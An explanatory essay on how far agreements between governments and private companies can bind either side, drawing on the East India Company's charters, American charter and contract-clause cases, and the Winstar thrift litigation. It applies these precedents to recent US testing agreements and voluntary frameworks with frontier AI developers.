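# Binding agreements between states and private companies: historical precedents and what they imply for frontier AI developers

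## What makes an agreement between a state and a company binding?

A state-firm agreement is any negotiated undertaking between a government and a private company, whether or not a court can enforce it. Governments have used such agreements for about four centuries to open trade routes, extract oil, build ports and settle lawsuits, and more recently to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before public release. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All three are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may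 hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Calling these arrangements agreements does not settle what would happen if one side stopped performing.

### The forms an agreement can take

The oldest form is the charter, in which a crown or legislature creates a company and gives it powers, often including a monopoly, on stated terms. Elizabeth I's 1600 charter to the East India Company is a famous example.

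A concession gives a company the right to exploit a resource or run a service for a fixed period, though lawyers use the word loosely. *State Contracts* (2004), a guide from the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), treats the concession as one common type of "state contract", meaning a contract between a state (or a state entity) and a foreign person or company. The broader modern term is "investment contract". UNIDROIT (2026), an intergovernmental institute for private law, uses it to cover concessions, joint ventures, share purchases, construction contracts and public-private partnerships. These contracts are long and high in value, serve a public purpose, and involve two parties with very different powers. UNIDROIT is drafting model terms with the International Chamber of Commerce, which invited public comments on the draft until 15 September 2026 (ICC 2026).

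A consent decree is a court order that adopts a settlement between the government and a company it has sued or was about to sue. A company that breaks the decree is therefore disobeying a court, and a judge can punish it for contempt. If it broke an ordinary settlement, it would instead face a new claim for breach of contract.

A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do. Officials often choose this form because they want no legal obligation, but a document with that title can still be binding if a court finds from its wording that the parties meant to create legal duties.

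The least binding kind of agreement is the pledge, or voluntary commitment, a company's public promise to a government with no agreed penalty for breaking it. Washington's recent dealings with AI developers are close to this kind. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on the framework that August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know its details, according to Forlini (*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation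 framework*, 2026).

### Why a company cannot sign a treaty

None of these forms is a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, and a parallel set of rules covers agreements involving international organisations such as the United Nations. Neither set of rules covers agreements between states and companies. A company exists under the law of some state and ordinarily cannot make international law with another. Its contract with a state remains a contract even if a foreign minister signs it and a parliament ratifies it. Two governments can partly get around this by concluding a treaty with each other about a private project, and UNCTAD gives the Channel Tunnel as an example, but the parties to such a treaty are still the two states.

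The classic answer to which law governs a company's contract with a state comes from the Serbian Loans case. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, decided the case on 12 July 1929. Serbia had borrowed from investors in France by issuing bonds, and various loan documents promised payment in gold. By 1927 the franc had fallen to about a fifth of its old value, and Serbia was paying the interest in paper francs. Only states could appear before the Permanent Court, so France took up the bondholders' cause, and in April 1928 the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the court.

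The Court held that any contract other than one between states acting as subjects of international law is based on the domestic (or "municipal") law of some country. Serbian law governed the substance of these debts, but Serbia still lost because the judges interpreted the loans as promising repayment at gold value.

In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Pessôa*, the Brazilian judge said the Court should never have heard the case. He cited the majority's own description of dealings between Serbia and its lenders as relations "which are, in themselves, within the domain of municipal law". If that was right, he argued, a breach was "merely a matter of private law", and France was only repeating the bondholders' claim under its own name. The majority replied that once the two governments disagreed, there was a separate dispute between states, which both had agreed to submit to the Court. Pessôa and the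 majority disagreed about jurisdiction, but they agreed that domestic law governs the contract. The International Court of Justice took the same approach in 1952, when it refused to treat Iran's concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company as a treaty.

The domestic law that binds a borrowing state can be another country's. When Ukraine was sued in London over its debt, it argued that its own constitution and laws had left it without capacity to make the contract. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument. According to Hearsay, an Australian bar journal, the court held that a state Britain recognises can make a contract under a system of domestic law whatever its own constitution provides.

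Most investment contracts, however, choose the law of the host state, the state where the company operates. UNIDROIT gives sensible reasons for this choice (the project and its regulators are there), but it lets one party control the law that governs the contract. In several legal systems a contract cannot restrict the legislature at all, though the state may owe compensation if new legislation overrides the contract. From the 1950s, some lawyers responded with a theory of "internationalisation", which holds that certain clauses can move a contract, at least for some purposes, from the host state's law to an external legal system. Examples include a clause sending disputes to arbitration abroad and a stabilisation clause, in which a state promises not to change the deal through later legislation. The theory remains contested, and UNIDROIT expressly declines to build on it.

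International law plays a limited role, because a state does not violate it merely by breaking a contract. According to UNCTAD, the breach must also involve a denial of justice in the local courts, a seizure of property without adequate compensation, an act of government rather than an ordinary commercial act, or a treaty in which the state promised other states that it would honour its contracts with their nationals. These conditions all concern foreign companies. An agreement between the US government and Microsoft has no foreign party, so whether it is binding depends almost entirely on American domestic law.

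### Two promises and two problems

Whether an agreement between a state and a company is binding is two questions, because the agreement usually contains a promise from each side. A device that secures the state's promise may do nothing to secure the company's.

A state's promise to a company is hard to enforce because the state can tax the company, cancel its licence or change the law, and its own courts may hear the complaint. The company therefore looks for a check outside the government's control, such as an arbitral tribunal in another country or the opinion of foreign lenders.

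Making the company keep its promise is hard for other reasons. The state usually has enough power, but it may not know what the company is doing, or may be unwilling to punish a firm whose services it depends on. UNIDROIT's draft gives governments many contractual remedies, including compelling performance, imposing penalties, hiring a third party at the company's expense, and suspending or terminating the contract. But a city with only one water supplier will be reluctant to terminate its contract, and the draft itself treats termination as a last resort, at least for breaches of environmental and social duties.

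Investment treaties protect companies against states, and the usual complaint is that investors "enjoy rights without correlative obligations enforceable against them", as UNIDROIT puts it. The investor typically starts the arbitration under such a treaty, and lawyers often dispute how far the state may counterclaim. Under a contract, either side can sue. Much of the law and procedure that grew up around foreign investment was therefore built to hold states to their commitments, while most of what governments now want from AI developers (testing, disclosure, restraint) raises the problem of holding companies to theirs.

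The first remains, though. In August 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier AI, citing an export-control directive that the Commerce Department issued on 12 June (Fortune, 2026). A company that expects the government to change the terms by directive has less reason to make concessions in a negotiation.

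Both problems call for what economists and political scientists call a credible commitment, which is a promise others can rely on because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A government that accepts arbitration abroad may be no more honest than before, but it now has more to lose by breaking its promise, and a sceptical investor can see that.

### Six tests of enforceability

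The legal consequences of a breach depend on the answers to six questions, which apply equally to a seventeenth-century charter and an AI testing agreement.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Is the duty precise? | The gold clause stood sometimes in Serbia's loan contracts, sometimes in the bonds and sometimes in the prospectuses, which gave Serbia room to argue that it owed only paper. |
| Who can bring a claim? | The French bondholders could not appear before the Permanent Court and needed France to do it for them. |
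| Before which forum? | An investor who distrusts the host state's courts may insist on arbitration abroad. |
| For what remedy? | Under UNIDROIT's draft, a state can hire someone else to do the work and charge the defaulting company. |
| With what information? | In August 2026 the White House planned to show its framework for vetting AI models only to selected companies, so outsiders could not check anyone's conduct against it. |
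| How easily can a party leave or change the terms? | In several civil-law countries the state may alter or end a public contract on its own, in the public interest. |

A strong result on one test does not make up for failure on another. A mining contract may set exact limits on pollution, provide a good tribunal and impose heavy damages, but if the government chooses not to sue, the people living downstream can do nothing under the contract, because contract law traditionally gives rights only to the parties. UNIDROIT proposes grievance procedures and community agreements to fill that gap. Failure on the last test can also undo success on the other five, because a company that may withdraw on thirty days' notice can escape even the strictest duty after thirty days.

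### Legal force and practical force

An agreement may pass all six tests and still go unenforced. The Permanent Court eventually upheld the Serbian bondholders' right to payment in gold, but for years they had done nothing to enforce it. Pessôa calculated that they received about 115 million francs' worth of interest between 1919 and 1924, when payment in gold would have brought them 244 million. They accepted the paper "without protest or claim". Pessôa took their silence as evidence that they had never believed in the gold clause, but the majority did not think they had lost their right by staying silent. The bondholders got no benefit from the clause until a government with its own standing took up the case.

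An agreement can also hold in practice without being legally binding. *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory* describes an old doctrine that treats a government loan as a "debt of honor" rather than an ordinary contract. On this view, only fear for its credit and good name binds the state. A rival doctrine treats the loan like any other civil contract. The difference may matter less to a lender than it seems, because a state that must borrow again next year has a strong reason to pay under either doctrine. A company can have a similar reason to keep a pledge if the government that received it is also a large customer or a regulator with other powers it could use.

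A simple condition covers both kinds of force. Let G be what a party gains by breaking its promise, L what it loses if someone detects the breach and makes it pay, and p the probability of that happening. Breach pays when

G > p × L

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until the government finishes its tests, and the delay would cost the firm $100 million. If officials have an even chance of discovering an early release, and an even chance of penalizing the firm once they discover it, the probability of a penalty, p, is 0.25. To deter the breach, the penalty must exceed $100 million divided by 0.25, or $400 million, which is four times what the firm would gain by breaking its promise.

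L includes any fine, but also lost government contracts, departing customers and a regulator less receptive to the company's concerns, so a pledge without any legal penalty can still have practical force. The condition also applies to governments. For a government, G may be votes or revenue, and L may be the higher interest that lenders will charge it.

This arithmetic is crude because it assumes that the party weighs gains and losses in proportion to their odds, and it puts a single number on things, such as reputation, that nobody can value well. Penalties are also limited, since a court cannot collect more than the law allows or than the company owns. Where the gain from breach is very large, as it might be for a firm racing its rivals to a new product, no lawful penalty may be high enough if p is low. The remaining option is to raise p through inspection, reporting duties or protection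 for employees who disclose a breach. Each doubling of p halves the penalty required.

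## Could governments hold chartered companies to their bargains?

The Crown and Parliament extracted a great deal from the English East India Company over two and a half centuries, but seldom by enforcing a charter as written. They usually waited until the Company needed money or a charter renewal, then wrote new terms. Breaches of the existing terms were unlikely to be discovered and punished, because the Company did most of its business where the government could barely observe it. In the eighteenth century, a ship took about five months to sail from England to India, so London had to wait about ten months for an answer to a question.

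### Loans for monopoly, 1600 to 1709

Elizabeth I's charter of 31 December 1600 gave a group of London merchants the exclusive right, for fifteen years, to trade anywhere between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. Outsiders who traded there could lose their ships and goods. The Crown could end the grant on two years' notice if the trade did not look profitable to the realm, or renew it for fifteen more years if it did. In exchange for the Crown's promise to keep competitors out, the merchants promised little beyond keeping their by-laws consistent with English law and staying out of ports where friendly Christian princes did not want them.

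The Crown was the first party to break its bargain with the East India Company. James I made the Company's charter perpetual in 1609, though he kept a power to end it on three years' notice if it harmed the nation. Charles I then licensed a rival association under Sir William Courten to trade in the same seas, and the Company had no practical way to hold the king to the charter. The rivalry lasted until Oliver Cromwell's charter of 1657 merged what remained of Courten's association into the Company. Cromwell also borrowed, for the state, £50,000 of the £85,000 the Dutch had agreed to pay for killing English traders at Amboyna and shutting the Company out of the Spice Islands.

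After the Restoration the Company's powers grew much faster than its duties. Charles II's charter of 1661 allowed it to send out warships, try civil and criminal cases in its settlements, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it took over Bombay at a rent of £10 a year, and from 1677 it could mint coins. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) quotes the historian Philip Stern's judgement that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke these grants, and that they carried no duty of service to either.

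The monopoly itself survived a challenge in the 1680s, when the Company sued an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, who argued that a royal monopoly was void at common law. The judges ruled that the king had sole power over this trade and sided with the Company. After the revolution of 1688, royal authority was a weak basis for the monopoly. Parliament declared in the 1690s that the Crown could not grant such a monopoly alone, so the Company needed a statute. Meanwhile, a long war with France had left the government short of cash.

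The East India Company offered to lend the state £700,000 in return for a monopoly secured by law, as Ilbert recounts in *The Government of India*. Charles Montagu, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted more than the Company could raise. A competing group of investors lent £2 million and received its own charter in September 1698. More than a century later, the Company was still recounting these events in a petition to Parliament, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

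The two English companies agreed to unite in 1702 and did so in 1709, after Lord Godolphin had arbitrated the terms. *Parting Companies*, a history of the trading companies after 1688, treats the merger and the loans as the Company's "willing subordination" to the British state. But the debt also bound the state. Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying the money, and according to *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital*, a conference paper, the Crown could redeem the loan in theory but not in practice. Because the government held the Company's capital and could not afford to cancel its monopoly, this was probably the most credible commitment in the Company's history for both sides.

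### The £400,000 agreement of 1767

The Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robert Clive, its governor there, estimated the gross revenue at £4 million a year and the Company's net income at £1.65 million. Its shareholders soon received a dividend of 12.5 per cent, and politicians in London wanted a share for the public.

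William Pitt the Elder, by then Lord Chatham, considered revoking the East India Company's monopoly and letting other British merchants in, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019). He thought the state and the Company had a "mixed right" to the Bengal revenues as joint captors. The directors distinguished their trading profits from their territorial revenues and denied that the government had any claim to the latter. A parliamentary inquiry that opened in November 1766 never settled who owned Bengal. Instead, the two sides agreed that the Company would pay the Exchequer £400,000 a year and Parliament would let it keep the tax revenue. Parliament also restrained the Company's dividend, and in 1769 the parties renewed the arrangement for five years.

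The agreement met the first of the six tests because the duty was precise, but it did badly on information and remedy. Parliament had no reliable way to check what Bengal yielded. Its most serious sanction was to take away the monopoly, which would have damaged the business that was supposed to pay. The sum was also fixed, at about a quarter of Clive's estimate of net income, so it did not fall in a bad year.

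Famine struck Bengal in 1770, and History Home's *British India* gives a death toll of one-sixth of the population (other estimates run to about a third). According to the same account, the Company's territorial revenue fell by £400,000 and its military costs rose by over £160,000. Together these exceeded the whole annual payment. A commercial crisis in Europe made Indian goods hard to sell, and Dutch smugglers were taking the American tea trade. Srivastava also cites corruption and war, and says that within three years of the agreement the Company could no longer pay. In 1772 the directors declared a deficit and asked the prime minister, Lord North, for help.

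Parliament had expected an income from the Company and now had to rescue it. The proposed loan was £1.5 million, almost four years of the promised payments. Previous governments had lent to the Company without asking for oversight, but North attached conditions, including a governor-general for India. The directors petitioned against any infringement of "those sacred rights" and said they would rather refuse the money. They had good reason to fight hardest over appointments, because an official in India who had to wait ten months for an answer could start a war and make peace before anyone in London had a say.

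The Commons resolved that the Company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". North then declined to press the constitutional point, and he left the monopoly alone because it was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the loan as made in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the Indian territories. That fairly describes what ministers wanted, but the directors had conceded much less, according to their minutes.

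Parliament admitted at the start of the Regulating Act of 1773 that the powers granted by the East India Company's charters had not had "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses in India or at home. Parliament finally gained some control because the Company needed a loan.

### How Parliament took over, 1773 to 1858

Parliament used later crises and expiry dates in the same way.

| Act | What the state gained | What the Company kept |
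|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A governor-general and council for Bengal, and a Supreme Court at Calcutta | Its trade, the Bengal revenues and many appointments |
| 1784 | A Board of Control over the government of India, and a ban on schemes of conquest | Its trade and day-to-day administration |
| 1793 | A promise of £500,000 a year | The monopoly for another twenty years |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly of trade with India | The China monopoly and the administration of India |
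| 1833 | An end to all the Company's trade | The administration of India and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | Open competition for civil service posts that the directors used to fill | The administration of India |
| 1858 | Direct government of India by the Crown | A legal existence until 1874 |

In June 1782 Parliament called on the East India Company's directors to remove Warren Hastings, the first governor-general. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after he had gained ground in a war against the Marathas. Pitt the Younger's 1784 act then placed six commissioners over Indian affairs and forbade the Company to pursue conquest.

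The ban on conquest failed. The Company took land from Mysore in 1792 and 1799 and from Oudh in 1801, and it annexed the Punjab in 1849. Ministers, who had the power to enforce the ban, shared the blame because they now supervised the Company's Indian government and helped choose the people who ran it.

Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had defended the Company in 1767, tried to punish Hastings personally. The impeachment trial opened in 1788 and lasted seven years, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings. Burke had expected to lose because of the Company's connections in Parliament.

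### The missing half million

The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the company's trade monopoly for twenty years from 1 March 1794, after which the British Parliament could end it on three years' notice. In return, the public was supposed to receive £500,000 a year, but it received about £500,000 in total over the next nineteen years.

In 1797 the minister who had presented the bargain, evidently Henry Dundas, denied that he had ever promised the money. According to the Masonic Periodicals' *House of Commons* report, he said that it had always depended largely on peace and that the public had received half the annual sum in each of two years. In July 1806 a member named Jones told the Commons that £5.5 million of the £6 million then due was outstanding (Hansard). On 6 February 1812, by which time the full payments would have come to £9.5 million, a speaker whom IANS's *A Company in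 crisis* identifies as Thomas Creevey complained that the Company had paid only once in nineteen years. He added, in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* record of that day, that the Company's Indian debt had risen to £30 million, although the 1793 act required it to fall from £8 million to £2 million. A £12 million fund to guarantee the shareholders' capital had received nothing.

This may not have been a breach. One member in 1806 read the act as only suspending the payment when the Company was short of money, so the Company still owed the public the money. Charles Grant, a director, argued in 1812 that the Company had spent more than that sum on the government's behalf. His argument had some merit, since the Company had claimed £2.7 million from the government for troops and stores, and ministers conceded part of the claim in 1806.

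But the Company went on paying its shareholders. Lord Archibald Hamilton said that the directors had "no profits to pay the public" and yet "quite enough to pay themselves". The public's payment was never worth much, because it depended on a surplus and the Company drew up the accounts. A select committee had been studying the Company's finances for several sessions, but Creevey said that nobody inside or outside the House understood its reports.

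The expiry date worked far better than the payment clause. Hansard records that in April 1811 the Chancellor of the Exchequer moved to give the required three years' notice and to repay the £1.2 million the state still owed the Company. That debt had once protected the monopoly, but it was now small enough to clear. Merchants in Liverpool and Greenock were demanding access to the Indian trade. The Company could not easily resist them because it had just borrowed £1.5 million in government bills and another £2.5 million through a public loan to meet its Indian debts, as it acknowledged in Hansard's *Petition from the East India Company*. Parliament opened the Indian trade in 1813.

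### Delegated power claimed as a right

Historians have usually attributed Parliament's growing control over the Company to the Company's corruption, wars and bankruptcy. Srivastava proposes a further cause, that the Company had begun to claim sovereignty as its own.

She studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Few directors or shareholders used the word "sovereignty", so she also looked for claims about "rights". For the years 1750 to 1775, she counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item at directors' meetings. The count rose around peace settlements with the French and the Dutch, rose again after the grant of the *diwani*, and peaked in 1773.

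Srivastava sums up the mechanism as "war awakens sovereigns". To make peace with an Indian ruler or a European rival, the Company had to state what it held and by what title. After it conquered Bengal, it cited a Crown grant as its title less and less often. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against the new company, but in 1773 they spoke only of rights. Hastings went further and argued that the Company's authority over Benares came from Mughal law, not from any act of Parliament. Burke replied at Hastings's trial that no legislature had ever delegated absolute power.

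The study conflicts with two other accounts besides the one about misrule. Some historians describe the Company as an accidental and unwilling sovereign, and others attribute its ambitions to its officers in India. The minutes are strong evidence against both, because they show the London directors making the claim deliberately and often.

They are weaker evidence about why Parliament acted. North's bill may have provoked the directors into defending their rights, which would also make the count peak in 1773. The change in vocabulary was also not clear-cut. The directors already thought in the 1680s that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament stopped at England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed, and in 1783 they were again petitioning for their "rights and privileges". Parliament's interventions of 1767 and 1773 both began with money. The safest reading is that money determined when Parliament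 acted, while a century of possession made the Company's powers harder to take back. The judges in the Sandys case had foreseen this effect of possession, observing that long possession of the trade "will in time give a right".

### Virginia and the Dutch company

The Crown could destroy a chartered company that was weak enough. In 1624 the Court of King's Bench annulled the charter of the Virginia Company, which had founded the English colony at Jamestown. The Crown had brought a *quo warranto* action, which required the company to show by what authority it used its powers. By then the company was insolvent and its leaders were feuding. A Powhatan attack in 1622 had killed more than 300 colonists, and disease and hunger had killed many more. James I placed the colony under royal government.

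Annulment was a realistic threat in that case because the king lost little by carrying it out. He could send a governor to a few small settlements, and the company brought the Treasury little revenue. By 1772, however, the East India Company was taxing about ten million people in Bengal, twice the population of England, and the British state had no administration of its own there.

The Dutch East India Company was closer to its government from the beginning. In 1602 the Dutch authorities combined several competing merchant associations into a single company with a monopoly, and many of its directors came from the families that governed the trading towns. In 1691 the English company's directors cited it as a model of a government in Asia that paid for itself out of local taxes. These ties gave the Dutch state better information than Parliament ever had, but they also meant that the people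 who should have disciplined the company often had an interest in it. The company ran up enormous debts, and after the revolution of 1795 the new Batavian Republic took over its management and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

### Where the leverage came from, and who paid

An expiry date gave Parliament its best leverage because it reversed the burden of action. To punish a breach halfway through a term, ministers had to prove it and assemble a majority against a powerful company. At the end of a term the Company needed the majority. Its need for money worked in a similar way but was less dependable, since a bankrupt company could also force the state to rescue it. Rivals mattered when they offered something concrete, as Montagu's lenders did in 1698. (Parliament also had an advantage that American legislatures later lost when their Supreme Court ruled that a charter could be a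 constitutionally protected contract.)

But the Company had allies in Parliament. Some members held its stock, and several of its directors sat in the Commons. One of them, Hudleston, defended its trade when the House debated the Indian budget in July 1806. He said that its woollen exports employed more than 40,000 people, that it employed about 10,000 seamen, and that its commerce brought the Exchequer £3 million a year in duties (Hansard). If he was even roughly right, the taxes on the Company's trade were worth six times the £500,000 it was failing to pay, and a chancellor would have been reluctant to risk them to collect it. The Company also paid the salaries of the Board of Control, which supervised it.

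The people of Bengal had no part in any of these bargains. The Company's new wealth came from their taxes, so the £400,000 it promised the British government in 1767 gave the government an interest in how much it collected. The agreement contained no clause about famine. At Warren Hastings's impeachment trial in 1788, Burke told the Lords that the Company resembled an army going to pillage the people "under the pretence of commerce". Hastings was acquitted seven years later and Indians received no redress, though impeachment could not have compensated them even if he had been convicted.

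When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it protected the shareholders. According to *The Government of India*, Parliament charged the Company's debts to the revenues of India, along with a dividend of 10.5 per cent, or £630,000 a year. Parliament could end the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock, about £12 million in all. Until it did, Indian taxpayers had to fund the dividend.

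## Can a government bind its successors by contract with a company?

Parliament rewrote the East India Company's terms in 1773 and 1784, before its charter expired, and no English court could have stopped it. William Blackstone had explained in his *Commentaries* of 1765 that if one Parliament could bind the next, it would be that Parliament's superior, and Parliament has no superior. Americans inherited this principle but added a written constitution, whose Contract Clause forbids the states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". In 1810 the US Supreme Court used the clause to stop Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted. Justice David Souter traced the conflict between the principle and the clause in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

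A company has little reason to make concessions if no government can bind the next. But if every government can, a legislature in its final year can contract to exempt a company from laws that voters may badly want two decades later. American judges worked towards a position between these two extremes over nearly two centuries, mostly in disputes about charters.

### The college charter, 1819

The British Crown chartered Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1769 and put it under twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. The trustees removed the president, John Wheelock, in 1815. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), his efforts to return led the legislature to amend the charter and authorize a new board, which reappointed him. For a time, two Dartmouths operated, each with its own students and faculty.

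The new laws raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and had the governor and his council appoint the extra nine. They also created a board of twenty-five overseers with a veto over the most important decisions. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the old trustees. He reasoned that the charter was a contract because donors had given property relying on it, and that New Hampshire had taken on the Crown's obligations under it at the Revolution. He conceded that the framers of the Constitution had probably not been thinking of college charters, but he found nothing in their wording that excluded them. He also accepted that Parliament could lawfully have annulled the charter as soon as the Crown granted it, though doing so would have looked treacherous. The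 Court declared the state's laws void and awarded the trustees $20,000.

Marshall's ruling left legislatures free to alter any body that exercised political power or formed part of the government, so a company that ran courts and collected taxes, as the East India Company did, might have had little protection. But the reasoning also applied to ordinary business corporations. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, the historian Leonard Levy calls the case a boon to corporate capitalism and notes that the Court has never overruled the ruling's central doctrine.

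Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with Marshall, told legislatures how to avoid the result. If a legislature wants authority to change a charter, he wrote in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v Woodward*, "it must be reserved in the grant". Many states took this advice over the following decades. They wrote a power to amend or repeal into new charters, or passed a general law or constitutional provision that applied the power to all future charters. A company that accepted a charter on those terms had little basis for claiming a breach of contract when the state used the power, although courts still protected property the company had already acquired.

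### The free bridge next door, 1837

Massachusetts reserved no such power when it chartered a company in 1785 to build a toll bridge across the Charles River between Boston and Charlestown. The company was to collect tolls for forty years, paying Harvard College £200 a year for the loss of its ferry, and then hand the bridge to the state. In 1792 the legislature extended the term to seventy years.

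In 1828 Massachusetts chartered a rival to the Charles River Bridge. The new Warren Bridge started sixteen rods (about 80 metres) from the old one on the Charlestown side, and it was to become toll-free once its builders had recovered their costs, or after six years at most. Travellers switched, and the old company's right to charge tolls became worthless.

In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, the owners of the Charles River Bridge argued that their right to collect tolls for seventy years implied a promise by the state not to authorize a free bridge alongside. Roger Taney, who had succeeded John Marshall as chief justice, rejected the argument because he found no exclusive right in the charter. He held that courts must read an ambiguous public grant against the company. He took the rule from an English case in which a canal company could not charge boats that stayed on one level of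 its canal, because the statute allowed a toll only on goods that passed through a lock.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, Taney also noted that the owners had accepted the 1792 extension of their charter, even though the legislature had authorized another bridge a mile or two away in the same act and acknowledged that it might reduce their income. He also worried more broadly about railways, which were then ruining the turnpike companies. If courts began to imply monopolies, he warned, "you will soon find the old turnpike corporations awaking from their sleep".

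Politics probably contributed to the ruling. The justices had failed to reach a majority when they first heard the case, and by the second hearing, according to HistoryNet, President Andrew Jackson had appointed five of the seven. The two senior members dissented. But the rule lasted after those justices had left the court and became the unmistakability rule, under which a government gives up a public power only if it does so in terms too plain to mistake.

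Under this rule, a company can still be protected if its charter states the protection explicitly. A New York charter barred anyone else from building a bridge within two miles, and in 1866 the Court held that this bound the legislature. A similar clause in the 1785 charter would have protected the Charles River owners, though the legislature might have refused to include it.

### The lottery, 1880

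Even explicit charter terms did not protect the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society, a lottery company. The legislature chartered it in 1867 for twenty-five years. In return, the company paid $5,000 towards a university and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a per cent of its ticket receipts. Two years later, voters ratified a constitution that banned lotteries, including those the state had already authorized. When the attorney general sued to close the company in 1874, he admitted that it had kept every term of its charter.

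In *Stone v. Mississippi*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite agreed that the wording was strong enough to bind Mississippi for the full twenty-five years, if the legislature had the power to make such a promise. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," Waite wrote. The company held only a licence, which the people could withdraw at any time, "whether it be paid for or not". Shortly before, in *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick* (Oxford University Press), a federal district judge had reached the opposite result for a Louisiana lottery, reasoning that a state could not take away a company's vested rights on the ground that majorities now thought its business immoral.

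Lawyers call Waite's principle the reserved powers doctrine. It applies even when no clause reserves a power to amend, and Levy points out in *Stone v. Mississippi 101 U.S. 814 (1880)* that no such clause covered the lottery. The doctrine protects the police power, which is the general authority to legislate for health, safety and morals.

Waite tried to limit the doctrine by separating contracts about property, which the Constitution protects, from contracts about governing, which it does not. A state could still sell a tax exemption, because taxing was only a means to government. He admitted that the line was not always easy to draw. It has become harder since, because a modern state can defend almost any regulation on grounds of safety or public welfare. If *Stone* covered every contract that touched on regulation, no company could rely on one.

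### The savings banks, 1996

The Court faced that problem after the American savings bank crisis. Savings banks, or "thrifts", had made long mortgages at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned, and 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. In 1985 regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion, but the federal agency that insured their deposits had only $4.55 billion in reserves. The regulators therefore persuaded healthier firms to take over failing thrifts, and compensated them largely with favourable accounting treatment.

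Glendale Federal's takeover of a Florida thrift in 1981 is the clearest example. The Florida thrift owed $734 million more than its assets were worth, and closing it would have cost the insurer about $800 million, even after selling the assets. Glendale's own net worth was $277 million, so the merger would have left it insolvent by about $460 million. The regulators let Glendale record the Florida thrift's shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", although goodwill normally represents what a buyer pays for a firm's customers and reputation. Glendale could count this asset towards the capital that every thrift had to hold, and write it off over forty years.

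Writing off the goodwill slowly also made the deal look profitable. A failed thrift's old mortgages were worth less than their face value, and the buyer could usually record the difference as income over about seven years. If the whole $734 million gap came from such mortgages, Glendale could at first have reported gains of about $105 million a year, against a goodwill expense of about $18 million a year.

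Congress came to regard these methods as gimmicks that had made the crisis worse. In 1989 it required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 per cent of their assets and phased out the use of goodwill to meet the requirement. More than 500 thrifts reported falling short of the new standards. Regulators seized and liquidated Winstar's and Statesman's thrifts, which investors had formed under similar deals, while Glendale survived by raising private money. All three companies sued the government for breach of contract.

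Seven of the nine justices held the government liable, though no opinion had a majority on every point. Souter, writing for four of them, said the regulators had promised to cover the loss if Congress changed the law, not that Congress would leave it alone. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who can't control the weather but can promise rain tomorrow and pay if the day is dry. The thrifts sought damages rather than an exemption from the new capital rules, and a government that pays damages keeps its power to legislate. On this reading the contracts surrendered no public power, so neither the unmistakability rule nor *Stone* barred the claims.

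However, damages can have the same effect as an exemption. If a state promises not to tax a company, later taxes it anyway, and then has to refund the payments as damages, the company ends up not bearing the tax. Souter would apply the unmistakability rule to such a claim because he looked at the effect of enforcing the promise, not at what the company called its remedy.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, thought Souter's distinction would cover nearly every contract, since each is in effect a promise to perform or pay. He applied the unmistakability rule and found that the regulators' promise satisfied it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented and, by Souter's account, would have considered damages only if the government had unequivocally surrendered its power. Souter answered that this would cast doubt on most government contracts and raise the price of all of them.

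Scalia's criticism has merit, because large enough damages can deter a legislature as surely as an injunction, and Souter admitted that such contracts might discourage needed regulation. But in 1989 an injunction would have left hundreds of thrifts operating on capital that existed only on paper. With damages, the new rule applied to every thrift, and taxpayers owed compensation to those the government had promised to protect.

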